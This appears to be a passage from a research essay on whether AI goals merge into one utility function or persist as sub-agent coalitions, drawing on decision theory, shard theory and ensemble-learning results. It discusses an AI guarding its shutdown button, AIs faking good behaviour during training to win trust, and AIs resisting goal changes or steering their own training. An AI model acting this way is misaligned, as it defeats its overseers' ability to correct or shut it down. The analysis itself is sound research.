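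*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turned this reply into theorems. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent may choose any still-acceptable plan that wasn't strictly worse than another such plan at an earlier stage. An agent with gaps in its preferences that follows this rule never chooses a plan it could foresee to be worse than another available plan, even when chance affects the outcome. It also never has to choose against its own preferences. Wentworth and Lorell's claim that avoiding dominated strategies implies utility maximisation is therefore not true in general, though it may hold for agents that judge each trade alone.

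Petersen also asked whether such an agent would gradually come to act as if it had no gaps in its preferences, a change Petersen calls trammelling. A mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the hay, and anyone watching can then predict where it will end up, but the mule hasn't acquired a preference for hay. When an agent meets options it didn't foresee, some trammelling can occur, but only up to a limit. If the agent can compare options within each of ten groups but not between groups, its choice always remains arbitrary among at least ten options.

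In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that the agent merely does all its trammelling at the start. Once it has chosen a plan, it acts as if its preferences were complete, and an AI whose plan involves an unpressed button would protect the button from being pressed. Petersen answered that the same agent might choose differently if it faced the same choice again, which a preference would rule out, and that Thornley's proposal contains further requirements about the button. Petersen had not yet worked out how an agent that met all of those requirements would behave. Wentworth's worry seems to matter more for an engineer, who needs the AI to leave the button alone during a single run.

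The theorems concern one agent with one incomplete set of preferences. In the same exchange, Petersen noted that building such an agent out of several sub-agents is a different project, and that collusion between them looks like the main initial hurdle. The example of John and David shows why. Under the Caprice rule, John has to allow a swap from mushroom to anchovy, which he likes less, even though the trading might stop there. If he still had a veto, he would want something in return for not using it. The rule can therefore replace the contract only if the sub-agents have already given up their separate vetoes. Thornley and Petersen show that incomplete preferences can survive, but their results give no reason to think that rival sub-agents can.

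The gaps might not even survive, since Thornley concedes that an agent has no evident reason to protect them. An agent that prefers x to y will resist having this preference reversed, because it would then choose y. But if the agent has a gap between x and y and someone fills it with a preference for x, the agent will choose x, which it never objected to. In this respect, gaps are like the idle strategies that training neither removes nor maintains.

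### When the deal falls through

Wentworth and Lorell concede that actual sub-agents might fail to reach the deal for several reasons. One is that the sub-agents have different beliefs about future offers. John gives way on anchovy in the hope of getting pepperoni later. If John thinks pepperoni offers will be rare and David thinks they will be common, each expects to give more than they get, and there may be no contract both would sign. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might make a deal possible, since people with different beliefs can each expect to gain by betting against each other.

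They also accept that bargaining can break down. Given the offers and utilities in the table, if John always yields, both gain from any contract in which David yields with a probability above 4/9. John does best when that probability is 1, where he gains 0.08 on average and David gains only 0.032. At 4/9, John gains nothing and David gains 0.072. Holding anchovy level gives a probability of 7/9, but neither has to accept that, and each could hold out for better terms.

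Commenters on *Why Not Subagents?* added that contracts may be difficult to make. One cited the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, an economics result that a buyer and a seller who each keep their valuation private can't always make worthwhile trades. Another pointed to irreversible choices. If two castaways expect a boat that can save only one of them, no later trade can compensate the one left behind. Wentworth agreed that where a necessary trade can never happen, the argument shows only that the group loses nothing by completing its preferences, not that it gains.

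Another comment was about how good the contract is. Suppose the only possible offers are anchovy for mushroom, which arrives once on average, and pepperoni for anchovy, which arrives three times on average. The commenter calculated that David can yield only a third of the time if anchovy is to stay level. If one offer of each kind arrives, the pair therefore miss the pepperoni in two cases out of three. The reply was that the contract is only meant to show that an improvement exists, and that a better contract may be available.

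Enforcement is also a problem. Once the pair hold anchovy, David would rather keep it, and will honour the promise only if forced to. Wentworth and Lorell allow arbitrary contracts and assume that the parties keep them. Sub-agents inside a neural network have no courts to enforce a contract, and it is unclear what else would.

### Could training do the work of the contract?

John and David are inconsistent, since they ignore the future when they trade but plan carefully for it when they sign an agreement. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the planning could come from outside, from a designer, evolution or gradient descent. Training would adjust the parts' preferences in advance, and the short-sighted parts would then act on them. The parts wouldn't have to negotiate, reveal private information or keep promises, so most of the problems with bargaining would disappear.

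Thornley agrees that a far-sighted optimiser can sometimes improve a short-sighted agent in this way, but not always. Suppose an agent with no preference between A and B faces one of two equally likely situations and can't tell which. In one, choosing B leads to a later offer of something slightly better than A. In the other, choosing A leads to a later offer of something slightly better than B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, it misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so giving it a fixed preference between A and B doesn't help. If the first situation has a probability of 0.6, always choosing B reduces the chance of a miss to 0.4, but only foresight can reduce it further. Wentworth answered that small examples like this leave out most possible trades, and that even here the agent has no reason to prefer keeping the gaps in its preferences.

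Gradient descent could replace the contract only if training scored the final pizza rather than each swap, because a swap from mushroom to anchovy brings John no immediate benefit. Christiano's argument that training discourages collusion covered only parts trained on immediate results, and such parts would never learn to make this concession. The relevant pairs of offers would also have to come up often enough. In the table, the randomised contract changes the chance of the better pizza by less than five percentage points, which may be a weak signal among everything else that training optimises.

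More importantly, a contract needs the consent of both parties, whereas gradient descent follows a single score. That score assigns a number to every pizza, so it already ranks anchovy against mushroom. If it matches John's utilities, training will push the system to ignore David, through the same kind of selection that removed Bob's answers in Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment. Training would reproduce the compromise only if the score gave weight to both sets of preferences, in which case the designer would already have written the merged utility function. So gradient descent may well produce a unified system, but not for the reason the bargaining argument gives. Designers could also try to train for gaps deliberately, as Thornley recommends, though Thornley was unsure whether gradient descent would make this difficult.

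Bales doubts that training would make a system fully coherent. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when every director's preferences are consistent. Removing every such flaw takes effort that developers could spend on other abilities, and it helps only if someone would have exploited the flaw. Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that an exploitability argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model how an AI behaves. But Bales also points out that one can describe any behaviour as maximising some expected utility. Calling a system a single agent is therefore informative only if one also says what its utility function is about, such as pizzas or money.

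Bales draws the weaker conclusion that optimization pushes systems towards coherence mostly in situations they are likely to meet, and especially where exploitation is a serious risk. A system might then behave like one agent in the kinds of trade that were common in training, and like a deadlocked committee in others.

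## Whether many goals simplify into one or persist as a coalition

A mind might also lose goals without competition or bargaining among them, because a few simple goals are easier to represent than many complicated ones. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, laid out such an argument in an attempt to reconstruct Eliezer Yudkowsky's thinking. Ngo doesn't claim that he endorses it or that Yudkowsky would.

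The argument starts from the idea that intelligence is largely a matter of finding patterns, which let a mind store less information. Someone who recognises a cat in a photograph doesn't have to remember every pixel. As AIs become more intelligent, their representations of the world should therefore become more compressed. An AI builds its goals from the same representations. It can't aim to make people happy without some concept of people and of happiness, so the pressure to compress should apply to its goals too.

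Ngo suggests that the simplest goals have few limits on where they apply and can be scored by adding up many separate parts. The seemingly modest goal of making as many squiggles as possible in one room is more complex than making them everywhere, because it requires a definition of a room, with all its edge cases. If an AI keeps compressing its goals, they should therefore drift towards filling the universe with some small pattern that is worthless to humans. Ngo compares this to the way some utilitarians start out valuing honesty, dignity and kindness, and come to see them all as rough guides to maximising pleasure.

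Rewarding better goals in training may not prevent this simplification, because an AI that understands it is in training may behave well whatever its goals are, in order to win people's trust. Its goals then hardly affect its behaviour, so different goals earn nearly the same reward, and a slight pressure towards simplicity may determine which survive. Similarly, among the circuits with identical outputs, only weight decay favoured one over another.

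Ngo added in a comment that the argument doesn't require the AI to have only one goal. This qualification matters less than it seems, because an AI that wanted sixteen kinds of squiggle and added up the totals would still have a single utility function.

### What compression might leave alone

One objection Ngo raises to the argument is that heavily compressed knowledge is slow to use. In principle, all of chemistry follows from the Standard Model of particle physics, but nobody has time to derive it, so chemists remember facts about chemistry. Similarly, a park ranger who learns evolutionary theory doesn't forget what the animals in the park eat. The theory organises what the ranger knows and adds to it.

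Ngo therefore replaces compression with "systematicity", roughly the extent to which a mind could rederive its detailed knowledge from a few general principles. Ngo compares a mind with simple representations to a company with few employees, and a systematic mind to a company with few competing power blocs. The second company can still have thousands of employees doing different jobs. So the revised argument implies fewer conflicting goals, but no longer implies that parts with different functions will disappear.

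A commenter objected that a shorter description of a goal doesn't make the goal itself simpler. Suppose an AI's goal is to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers one to ten, and it then learns the concept of an even number. It can now describe its goal in fewer words, but it will still pick from the same five numbers. Another commenter noted that dogs seem to have more complex goals than single-celled organisms, and humans more complex goals than dogs, because a cleverer mind can want things that a simpler one can't represent.

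Ngo replied that many goals don't survive a change of concepts so neatly. Someone who wanted to reach the edge of the earth, and then learned that the earth is round, could keep the old goal only by imagining a world with different physics. It would be more natural to adopt a nearby goal that is simple in the new terms, such as going into space. This is a good reason to expect goals based on mistakes to change, but a weaker reason to expect an AI to drop a goal that still makes sense, like picking one of those five numbers. Goals also differ from beliefs in that they don't have to match the world.

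Ngo responds to this last point that goals and beliefs are hard to separate, and that an agent with many conflicting goals and no easy way to settle disputes will struggle to act coherently. This response depends on the problems that conflict causes, but a mind could avoid conflict by giving each goal its own domain.

### Shards and the planner that might replace them

Shard theory describes how a mind could acquire many goals. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises the theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed to explain how human values form. A shard is an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. Enough of these events produce a friendship shard, which makes the person more likely to choose plans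 that involve friends. Shards that favour different plans compete in what the theory compares to bidding.

Pope argued in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP that deep learning and human learning work in much the same way, mostly through prediction, with a little reinforcement. In Pope's view, a network doesn't simply adopt its training objective as a goal. GPT-4 learned by reducing its errors in predicting text, but it doesn't normally try to reduce them. If Pope is right, a trained AI's values might look like a collection of habits and desires that different situations bring out.

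The dispute is about what happens to such a collection later. One proponent of shard theory imagined a mind with a shard for dogs and a shard for diamonds. If the dog shard causes daydreams during work, the mind may end up with fewer dogs and diamonds, so both shards favour a change. The proponent accepted that many such minds would come to maximise expected utility, but considered this a mild claim. The shards would reject any utility function they could foresee leading to a universe tiled with dog-squiggles and diamond-squiggles, and would focus on removing the conflicts they expected to face.

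A critic asked why the shards would stop there, since a utility function that represented both values would prevent every future conflict, including unforeseen ones, and make it easier to merge with other agents. The shards might also choose a bad function by mistake, or competition with other AIs might force them to unify too early. Another critic pointed out that an agent with a utility function will want to keep it, whereas nobody knows what a collection of shards would want to become.

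A related proposal is that training itself would produce a unified planner. Suppose a mind has learned to be alert when it hears crunching noises in a forest at night. If it works out that this habit is for avoiding ambushes, it can also watch for strange smells and take precautions in places where nothing would trigger the habit. It can then ask what avoiding ambushes is for, and continue until one goal accounts for all of its habits. The writer who proposed this expected varied training environments to favour such a planner because it can build new habits in new settings. The old habits would remain because they are faster in familiar situations.

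A proponent of shard theory replied that shards might use the planner as a tool, so that it would serve many goals. *Is strong coherence anti natural* goes further and suggests that systems produced by gradient descent or natural selection don't converge on one fixed utility function, even under more selection. Even if the planner did take over, the mind would lose only its plurality of goals and would still contain many specialised habits.

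### A coalition that protects its members

The objection Ngo finds most compelling is that AIs will resist changes to their goals, just as an agent resists having a preference reversed. An AI can't keep its goals completely fixed, though. A medieval believer whose chief aim is to reach heaven has to drop or adapt that aim if they later conclude that there is no heaven.

In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo makes three assumptions about how an agent would balance keeping its goals against making them more systematic. The first is that its goals behave like sub-agents that understand their situation and protect themselves. The second is that the agent also has a higher-level goal of systematising its goals, and that this goal bargains with the others. The third is that outside incentives influence each goal's bargaining position without dominating the agent's behaviour.

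On these assumptions, early goals can matter a great deal. A crude goal might gain some influence while the other goals are also crude, and keep it after they become far more sophisticated, much as childhood ambitions still influence adults. Two equally intelligent AIs could end up with very different goals because they started with different ones. Squiggle maximisation is the special case in which the goal of systematising has overwhelming bargaining power.

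Ngo calls all of this speculative. Sub-agents that understand their situation are more plausible if each corresponds to something as large as a worldview. Gradient descent also does not need a network's consent to change it, although a future AI might influence its own training by choosing the data, controlling which actions it tries, or persuading its developers.

The hardest problem is making agreements binding. A later self may face strong pressure to break a promise that an earlier, more ignorant self made, and the earlier self may have been unable to predict whether the later one would keep it. Ngo tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's promises can't expect its future selves to keep its own. Promises may also become easier to keep as the agent acquires more resources. This gives the agent a reason to keep the easy ones, but enforcement is needed for promises that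 remain hard to keep.

### Fairness and the independence axiom

Scott Garrabrant, whose work influenced Ngo's, argues that a rational coalition doesn't have to maximise expected utility. Garrabrant rejects the independence axiom, which says that an agent that prefers B to A must also prefer a gamble between B and C to a gamble between A and C with the same odds.

In Garrabrant's example, a couple are deciding where to live. The wife prefers Atlanta and the husband prefers Boston. His preference is stronger, so if those were the only options they would choose Boston. But there is an 80% chance that he will be offered a job in California. He would like living there much more than in either city, and she would like it about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if he gets the offer and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because the plan favours him in the more likely case.

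Garrabrant's rule can produce this choice because it ranks options by the product of the two expected utilities instead of their sum. For illustration, say California is worth 10 to the husband and 1 to the wife.

| Plan | Husband | Wife | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Boston | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 8.2 | 1.4 | 11.5 | 9.6 |
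| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 8.8 | 1.0 | 8.8 | 9.8 |

The sum favours Boston both times, as independence requires. The product favours Boston when California isn't an option and Atlanta when it is.

Garrabrant argued that no one could exploit the couple by waiting until the job falls through and then charging them a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston, because they would refuse to pay and stick to the plan they had agreed was fair. One commenter thought the couple could do better by choosing Boston and having the husband compensate the wife. Garrabrant replied that the example assumes such compensation isn't practical, which is why it concerns a decision as large as where to live.

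A commenter on Ngo's work raised a more general objection. When two agents merge, their expected utilities should lie on the Pareto frontier, which means that no other merger would make one better off without making the other worse off. If the agents can toss coins, they can reach any point between two achievable outcomes, so the frontier never bends inwards and every point on it maximises some weighted sum of the two utilities. The merged agent can therefore be an expected utility maximiser that maximises this sum, perhaps with a coin toss to settle ties.

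The couple's plan fits this objection. If they count the wife's utility double, California scores 12, Atlanta 7 and Boston 6, so the plan they chose maximizes an ordinary utility function. They violate independence only in the sense that they would have used different weights if California had never been an option. So the objection seems right about a merger that happens once, with all the possibilities known in advance.

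Ngo replies that real mergers aren't like this. Each party has a reason to exaggerate what it needs, and a party that learns it will get nothing has a reason to back out. Ngo expects agents to prefer procedures that work without trust, such as letting one person cut a cake and the other choose a slice. These procedures can also handle decisions that nobody foresaw.

Another critic compared a successful coalition to the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small organisms with specialised jobs that looks and behaves like a single jellyfish. The critic expects further optimization to turn an AI's sub-agents into specialised parts of a single whole in the same way. Ngo agreed that a coalition and a single maximiser become alike as agents approach perfect optimality. But before that point, an agent benefits from having a part that can object to a clever plan because similar plans tend to fail,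 even if that part can't find the flaw.

### Splitting an agent on paper

Ngo has also worked on a formal theory of coalitions with Su Hyeong Lee and Risi Kondor, in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and define the utility of each outcome as the logarithm of its probability, so an agent prefers the outcomes to which it gives the highest probability. A coalition combines its members' distributions P₁, P₂ and so on by logarithmic pooling:

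P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … / Z

The weights β₁, β₂ and so on add up to one, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This rule suits neural networks because they add scores before softmax turns the totals into probabilities, and adding scores amounts to multiplying probabilities. A member gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the coalition's distribution than under its own.

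With three outcomes, every member can gain. Suppose two flatmates each give pasta a probability of 80%. One gives curry 19% and fish 1%, and the other gives curry 1% and fish 19%. With equal weights, the coalition gives pasta about 90% and curry and fish about 5% each. Each flatmate's expected utility rises from about −0.540 to −0.509, because the coalition mostly avoids the dishes they disagree about.

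Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that the members can't all gain when there are only two outcomes. The coalition's probability for the first outcome must lie between the members' probabilities. The member with the higher probability gains from lowering it only if it is below one half, and the member with the lower probability gains from raising it only if it is above one half. These conditions can't both hold. They also prove that members can't all gain if the coalition averages their distributions, however many outcomes there are. Averaging the flatmates' distributions would reduce each one's expected utility to about −0.805.

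Another theorem shows that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as a logarithmic pool of any number of distinct sub-agents greater than one. Being able to write a system's distribution this way doesn't show that the system contains those sub-agents, because the same can be done for a fair coin. If one sub-agent gives heads a probability of 90% and another gives tails 90%, their equally weighted pool gives each side exactly 50%.

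A decomposition on paper therefore doesn't show that a machine contains different parts. Only experiments on the network itself could show that.

### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

If training or bargaining unifies an AI's goals, its choices should become more consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this on 23 language models. They used 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made the models choose between pairs of them. Then they fitted a utility function to each model's choices, giving every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The fitted probability that a model prefers x to y is

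Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the difference into a probability.

Larger models were more decisive, and a utility function predicted their choices more accurately. Random choices would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the share was below 1% in the largest models. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. When answering open-ended questions, the largest models chose their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. Larger models were also more opposed to having their preferences reversed, which fits Ngo's assumption that AIs will protect their goals, although the models were only stating preferences.

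These results are good evidence that the stated preferences of larger models are more orderly. They don't show that the models have no gaps in their preferences, because the prompt allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. Someone who couldn't rank a career in music against one in accounting would still have had to pick one. An orderly ranking also doesn't show whether a model has one goal or is a coalition that has reached a settlement, since John and David had an orderly ranking too once they signed their contract.

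Later work supports the trend but suggests it is less general. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) also found that more capable models were more coherent, in choices between real-world tasks. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) used a harder test, which took versions of a statement that differed in degree and compared them with 30 other statements. If a model has coherent values and likes something, it should choose stronger versions of it more often than weaker ones. Models did worse than earlier research had suggested, and whether they reasoned before answering seemed to matter more than their size.

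Even when a model's choices are consistent, the preferences they show may also have little influence on what it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utility functions fitted to seven models predicted about 94% of choices that hadn't been used to fit them, but the outcomes a model preferred didn't work as incentives. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries changed with its deployment context, which is closer to what shard theory would predict.

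Hägele and colleagues, who measured how much of a model's error varies between attempts, also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser stepping towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, the consistent part of their error fell much faster than the variable part. They seemed to learn what to aim for sooner than they learned to follow a long path towards it. A model can rank outcomes consistently and still pursue them erratically, so this finding is compatible with the results of Mazeika and colleagues.

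Some of the coherence also comes from training models directly for it. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes training that makes models behave the same way when prompts differ only in irrelevant details. It also reports that models' personas still drift during long conversations and tasks, and that models comply more readily with harmful requests the further they are from their usual persona. Developers therefore have a reason to keep training for consistency, which could make larger models more coherent even if optimization for other tasks did not.

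## Why combining different answers can beat the best single one

Even if a system's goals merge, it could still keep parts that make different mistakes. If the system averages several answers, errors in opposite directions can cancel, so the selection argument's assumption that combining strategies brings no gain can be false.

### Averaging and shared errors

Suppose several models each predict a number whose true value is y. Model i predicts fᵢ, and the ensemble predicts the average, f̄. Each model's error has two parts:

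fᵢ − y = (f̄ − y) + (fᵢ − f̄)

Squaring both sides produces a cross term, 2(f̄ − y)(fᵢ − f̄). This term averages to zero across the models, because deviations from an average always cancel. What remains is

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The ensemble's squared error therefore equals the members' average squared error minus the spread of their answers. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, trace this "ambiguity decomposition" to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby. They add that people often wrongly cite it as the reason all ensembles work, although it holds only for squared error and a plain average.

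If the target is 10 and three models predict 8, 11 and 14, their average prediction is 11, so the ensemble's squared error is 1. The models' own squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. Their spread, measured as the average squared distance from 11, is 6. The ensemble's error is the average model error minus the spread, or 7 − 6 = 1. Three models that all predict 11 also give an ensemble error of 1, with an average model error of 1 and no spread. More spread therefore doesn't make an ensemble more accurate by itself, since the first three models' larger errors cancel out its whole benefit.

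The decomposition guarantees only that the ensemble does at least as well as its average member. In the first example, it ties with its best member. To beat its best member, the ensemble needs errors that offset one another more closely. If the true value is 10, predictions of 8 and 13 average 10.5, for a squared error of 0.25, while the better of the two models has a squared error of 4.

How much averaging helps over many predictions depends on how often the models err in the same direction. Suppose that each of M models has errors with variance s², and that the correlation between any two models' errors is r. The variance of the sum of the errors contains M variances of s² and M(M − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by M² gives the variance of the average:

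s²(r + (1 − r)/M)

With s² = 1, the average of ten models has an error variance of 0.55 if r = 0.5 and 0.91 if r = 0.9. When r = 0.9, adding more models can't reduce the variance below 0.90, so a single model with 10% less variance than each of them would do as well. Anything that makes the models' errors more alike, such as language models copying one another's answers, raises r and reduces the benefit of averaging.

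The formula also leaves out any bias that the models share. If their estimates all tend to be 2 too high, their average will be too. Wood and colleagues prove that averaging models of the same kind doesn't reduce this bias, but mixing sufficiently different kinds does.

The formula and the penalty c for each part that a system keeps together determine when the convergence objection would succeed. Going from M models to M + 1 lowers the variance by s²(1 − r)/(M(M + 1)), so another model is worth adding only while this reduction exceeds c. If s² = 1 and c = 0.01, the best number of models is seven when r = 0.5 and three when r = 0.9. A single model is best only when r is above 0.98. Optimization would therefore trim the ensemble, but would reduce it to one model only if the models' errors were almost identical or the penalty was much larger.

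### Why voting is different

Classifiers choose among categories, which can't be averaged like numbers, so ensembles often vote instead. Suppose two members vote for A and one for B. If A is correct, the group is right although one member is wrong, so voting does better than the average member. If B is correct, the group is wrong although one member is right, so voting does worse. The members disagree by the same amount in both cases. Wood and colleagues prove that when an answer can only be right or wrong, the effect of disagreement depends on the correct answer, whatever rule is used to combine the answers.

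Over a whole test, differences in errors also help a majority vote when the models are usually right, and hurt it when they are usually wrong. If three models each get two of three questions right, and each misses a different question, the vote gets all three right. If each gets only one question right, again a different one, the vote gets none right.

Classifiers can also give probabilities, usually scored by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer. Suppose one model gives A a probability of 90% and another gives it 50%. Averaging the probabilities gives 70%, which improves on the two models' average score by 0.04 if A is correct and by 0.29 if B is correct. The benefit is never negative, but its size depends on which answer is correct. Logarithmic pooling, the rule that Lee, Kondor and Ngo used for coalitions, gives A a probability of 75% and an improvement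 of 0.11 either way. Wood and colleagues show that under this rule the ambiguity decomposition has an exact equivalent, in which the measure of spread doesn't depend on the correct answer.

They conclude that designers shouldn't try to maximise diversity, because it trades off against the members' quality. In one of their experiments with handwritten digits, an ensemble of small networks was more diverse than an ensemble of larger ones but performed worse, because its members were so much weaker.

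### What happens when training rewards spread

Since spread is subtracted from the error, it might seem sensible to reward it. A designer could train all the members together to minimise

average member error − β × spread

Each member trains independently when β = 0, and the objective is the ensemble's error when β = 1. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* tested both settings in 2023 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Independent training was more accurate with all eight network designs. For example, five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% accuracy when trained independently and 62.7% when trained jointly, while five SqueezeNets reached 56.3% and 42.7%, respectively.

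The paper's explanation is "learner collusion", in which members shift their predictions in opposite directions without changing the average. If the target is 10 and two models predict 10 + c and 10 − c, their average error and their spread are both c², so the objective is (1 − β)c². If β is below 1, training pushes c towards zero. If β is 1, the objective is zero for every c, so training doesn't discourage large offsets. If β is above 1, the objective falls without limit as c grows.

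In four regression tasks, the researchers subtracted each jointly trained member's constant offset. This removed about half of the apparent diversity without changing the ensemble's predictions. Dropping a few members at random also greatly increased the error of jointly trained ensembles, because the remaining members' offsets no longer cancelled out. According to the paper, members that rely on one another in this way can fit the training data but do worse on new data.

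*Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) suggests that this explanation is incomplete. It describes a method for training a non-surgical device that decodes speech from brain activity. The method averages the scores from several trials before calculating the loss, which is mathematically similar to training an ensemble jointly. It worked well, so diversity learned under a joint objective can carry over to new data. According to the paper, joint training also gives no net reward for inflating the spread of the members' predictions, because their individual errors grow by the same amount. The paper does not settle why joint training succeeds across trials but fails across models.

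In *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures*, Lin, Frazier and colleagues (2026) propose a different cause. When an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, each member's training signal from an example is proportional to its share of the total probability given to the correct answer. If one member gives that answer 90% and another gives it 1%, the second member's share is about 0.011. Training barely corrects the second member, even though it is badly wrong, because the ensemble already does fairly well without it. This resembles module collapse, in which the modules that most need training get the least.

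Lin and colleagues tested this on ensembles of language models that shared one frozen network and differed only in small sets of added weights. In one ensemble of eight, a member's share was below 0.01 on 75% of the test examples, compared with an equal share of 0.125. They then gave 10% of the weight in the objective to the members' individual losses. In the two-member example, this would raise the weaker member's share to about 0.06. The change improved the ensemble's loss on new data for all four language models they tried, even though they were no longer optimizing exactly that loss. With one of those models, pure joint training did worse even on the training data. Collusion alone can't explain this, since colluding members should fit the training data well.

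A small artificial problem in the same paper shows what the ensemble was missing. Each example has two coordinates. When the first is positive and the second is negative, the label is always 1, and when the signs are reversed it is always 0. Otherwise the label is random, with equal chances of 0 and 1. No single model of the type used can fit this pattern, but two together can. One predicts 1 whenever the first coordinate is positive, and the other predicts 1 whenever the second is negative. Each model alone misclassifies a quarter of all examples. But they agree where the label is certain and disagree where it is random, so their average gives the correct probability for every example, including 50% for the random ones.

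With eight members, 14 of 24 jointly trained runs had not found this division by an early checkpoint, and nine still had not after training five times as long. With just 1% of the weight on individual losses, all 24 found it quickly, but the runs that found it without individual losses ended with a slightly lower loss (0.362 versus 0.376). The best solution to the original objective was therefore diverse, but training often failed to reach it. This is evidence against the objection's second premise, that one strategy is best, but it also suggests that useful diversity may not appear by itself.

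Other researchers have tried to prevent ensemble members from becoming alike. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes classifiers that all read the output of one frozen network. Training on the same labels can lead them to make nearly the same decisions even though their weights differ, so the method trains them to disagree on inputs unlike the training data. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models trained one after another, partly because joint training can collapse. Its method rewards disagreement only on the most probable word, because a model might otherwise earn the reward in useless ways, such as by changing its probabilities for unlikely words.

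### Why stronger models gained less from disagreement

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles while encouraging or discouraging diversity in their members' predictions by different amounts. Encouraging diversity improved 73% of the small-network ensembles, but it made 61% of the large-network ensembles worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. Discouraging diversity hurt more than half of the small-network ensembles, but left 74% of the large-network ones as good as before or better.

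Their explanation is that large networks are mostly confident and correct. If every member already gives the right answer a probability of nearly 100%, a member can only become different by becoming worse. Encouraging disagreement did harm because most of the predictions it changed had been correct. Large networks could benefit from greater spread when the task was to predict a number, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. This can't happen when every member is already confident in the right answer, because no member can go above 100% to make up for another that falls below it.

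Abe and colleagues also built more than a thousand ensembles from separately trained networks. Among ensembles whose members were equally good, those that mixed different designs did slightly better. But choosing stronger members helped much more, even though the strongest networks made very similar predictions.

This is some of the best evidence for the convergence objection, because the models' errors became less diverse as the models improved, and this loss of diversity usually did little harm. But these were image classifiers on tasks where the large networks were usually right. The explanation implies that disagreement should be more useful on problems that even the best models often get wrong. Abe and colleagues also found that averaging several networks, each with its own random start, still helped in the strongest ensembles.

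### Diversity in a search: the Hong–Page theorem

Averaging works for numbers and probabilities, but you can't average two routes through a maze. For problems like this, a system usually generates many candidates, tests them and keeps the best. A weak problem solver can then be valuable if it makes progress where a stronger one gets stuck.

Lu Hong and Scott Page gave the best-known mathematical version of this idea in 2004, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Each solver starts from some solution, moves to one that is at least as good, and stops there. In a group, each member continues from where another stopped. The theorem assumes a finite set of possible solvers, a single best solution, and a single solver with the best average performance over all starting points. It also assumes that no solver reaches the best solution from every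 starting point, but that some solver can move on from any other solution.

Suppose there are four solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. Xavier gets from 1 or 2 straight to 4, but gets stuck at 3. Yolanda can get from 3 to 4 but can't improve on 1 or 2. If every starting point is equally likely, Xavier averages 3.75 and Yolanda 2.75. Ten solvers just like Xavier still average 3.75, because they all get stuck in the same place. Xavier and Yolanda together always reach 4.

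The theorem generalises this example. Hong and Page draw solvers at random from the set, with repeats allowed. If they draw enough solvers, the top performers are all copies of the single best one, whereas a random group of the same size contains every type, provided the group is large enough. With probability one, there are group sizes for which the random group does better.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized this theorem in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). Thompson pointed out that it needs another assumption, that no two solutions have equal value. Otherwise solvers could move back and forth between two equally good solutions. Even with that assumption added, Thompson argued, the theorem is trivial, because it compares copies of one solver who is assumed to fail sometimes with a group that is assumed to always succeed.

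Hong and Page also ran simulations in which solvers searched for the highest number among random numbers arranged in a circle. Each solver could check a few fixed distances ahead, and random groups did better than groups of the best individuals. Thompson attributed this to the known benefits of randomness in search, not to diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that random selection helps because it tends to make groups diverse. In another paper that year, Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues varied how random the landscape of numbers was. The advantage of random groups depended on this, and groups of the best performers could win on smoother landscapes, where skill at one problem carries over to others.

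Thompson seems right that the theorem's assumptions nearly contain its conclusion, so it doesn't show that diversity generally beats ability. The theorem is still useful as a list of conditions to check. Keeping a weaker part helps a search only if the best part gets stuck somewhere and the weaker one can continue from there, so Yolanda would not help a solver who never stopped at 3.

### Keeping an archive of different solutions

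Evolutionary algorithms can lose such parts too early. They keep a population of candidate solutions, copy the better ones and make random changes to the copies. Foxabbott's *Diversity Is All You Need (To Converge)* describes this as a race between two processes. Selection fills the population with copies of the current best candidate, while random changes occasionally produce one different enough to escape a local optimum. In one common scheme with 30 candidates, selection alone takes about 119 replacements on average to fill the population with copies of the best candidate.

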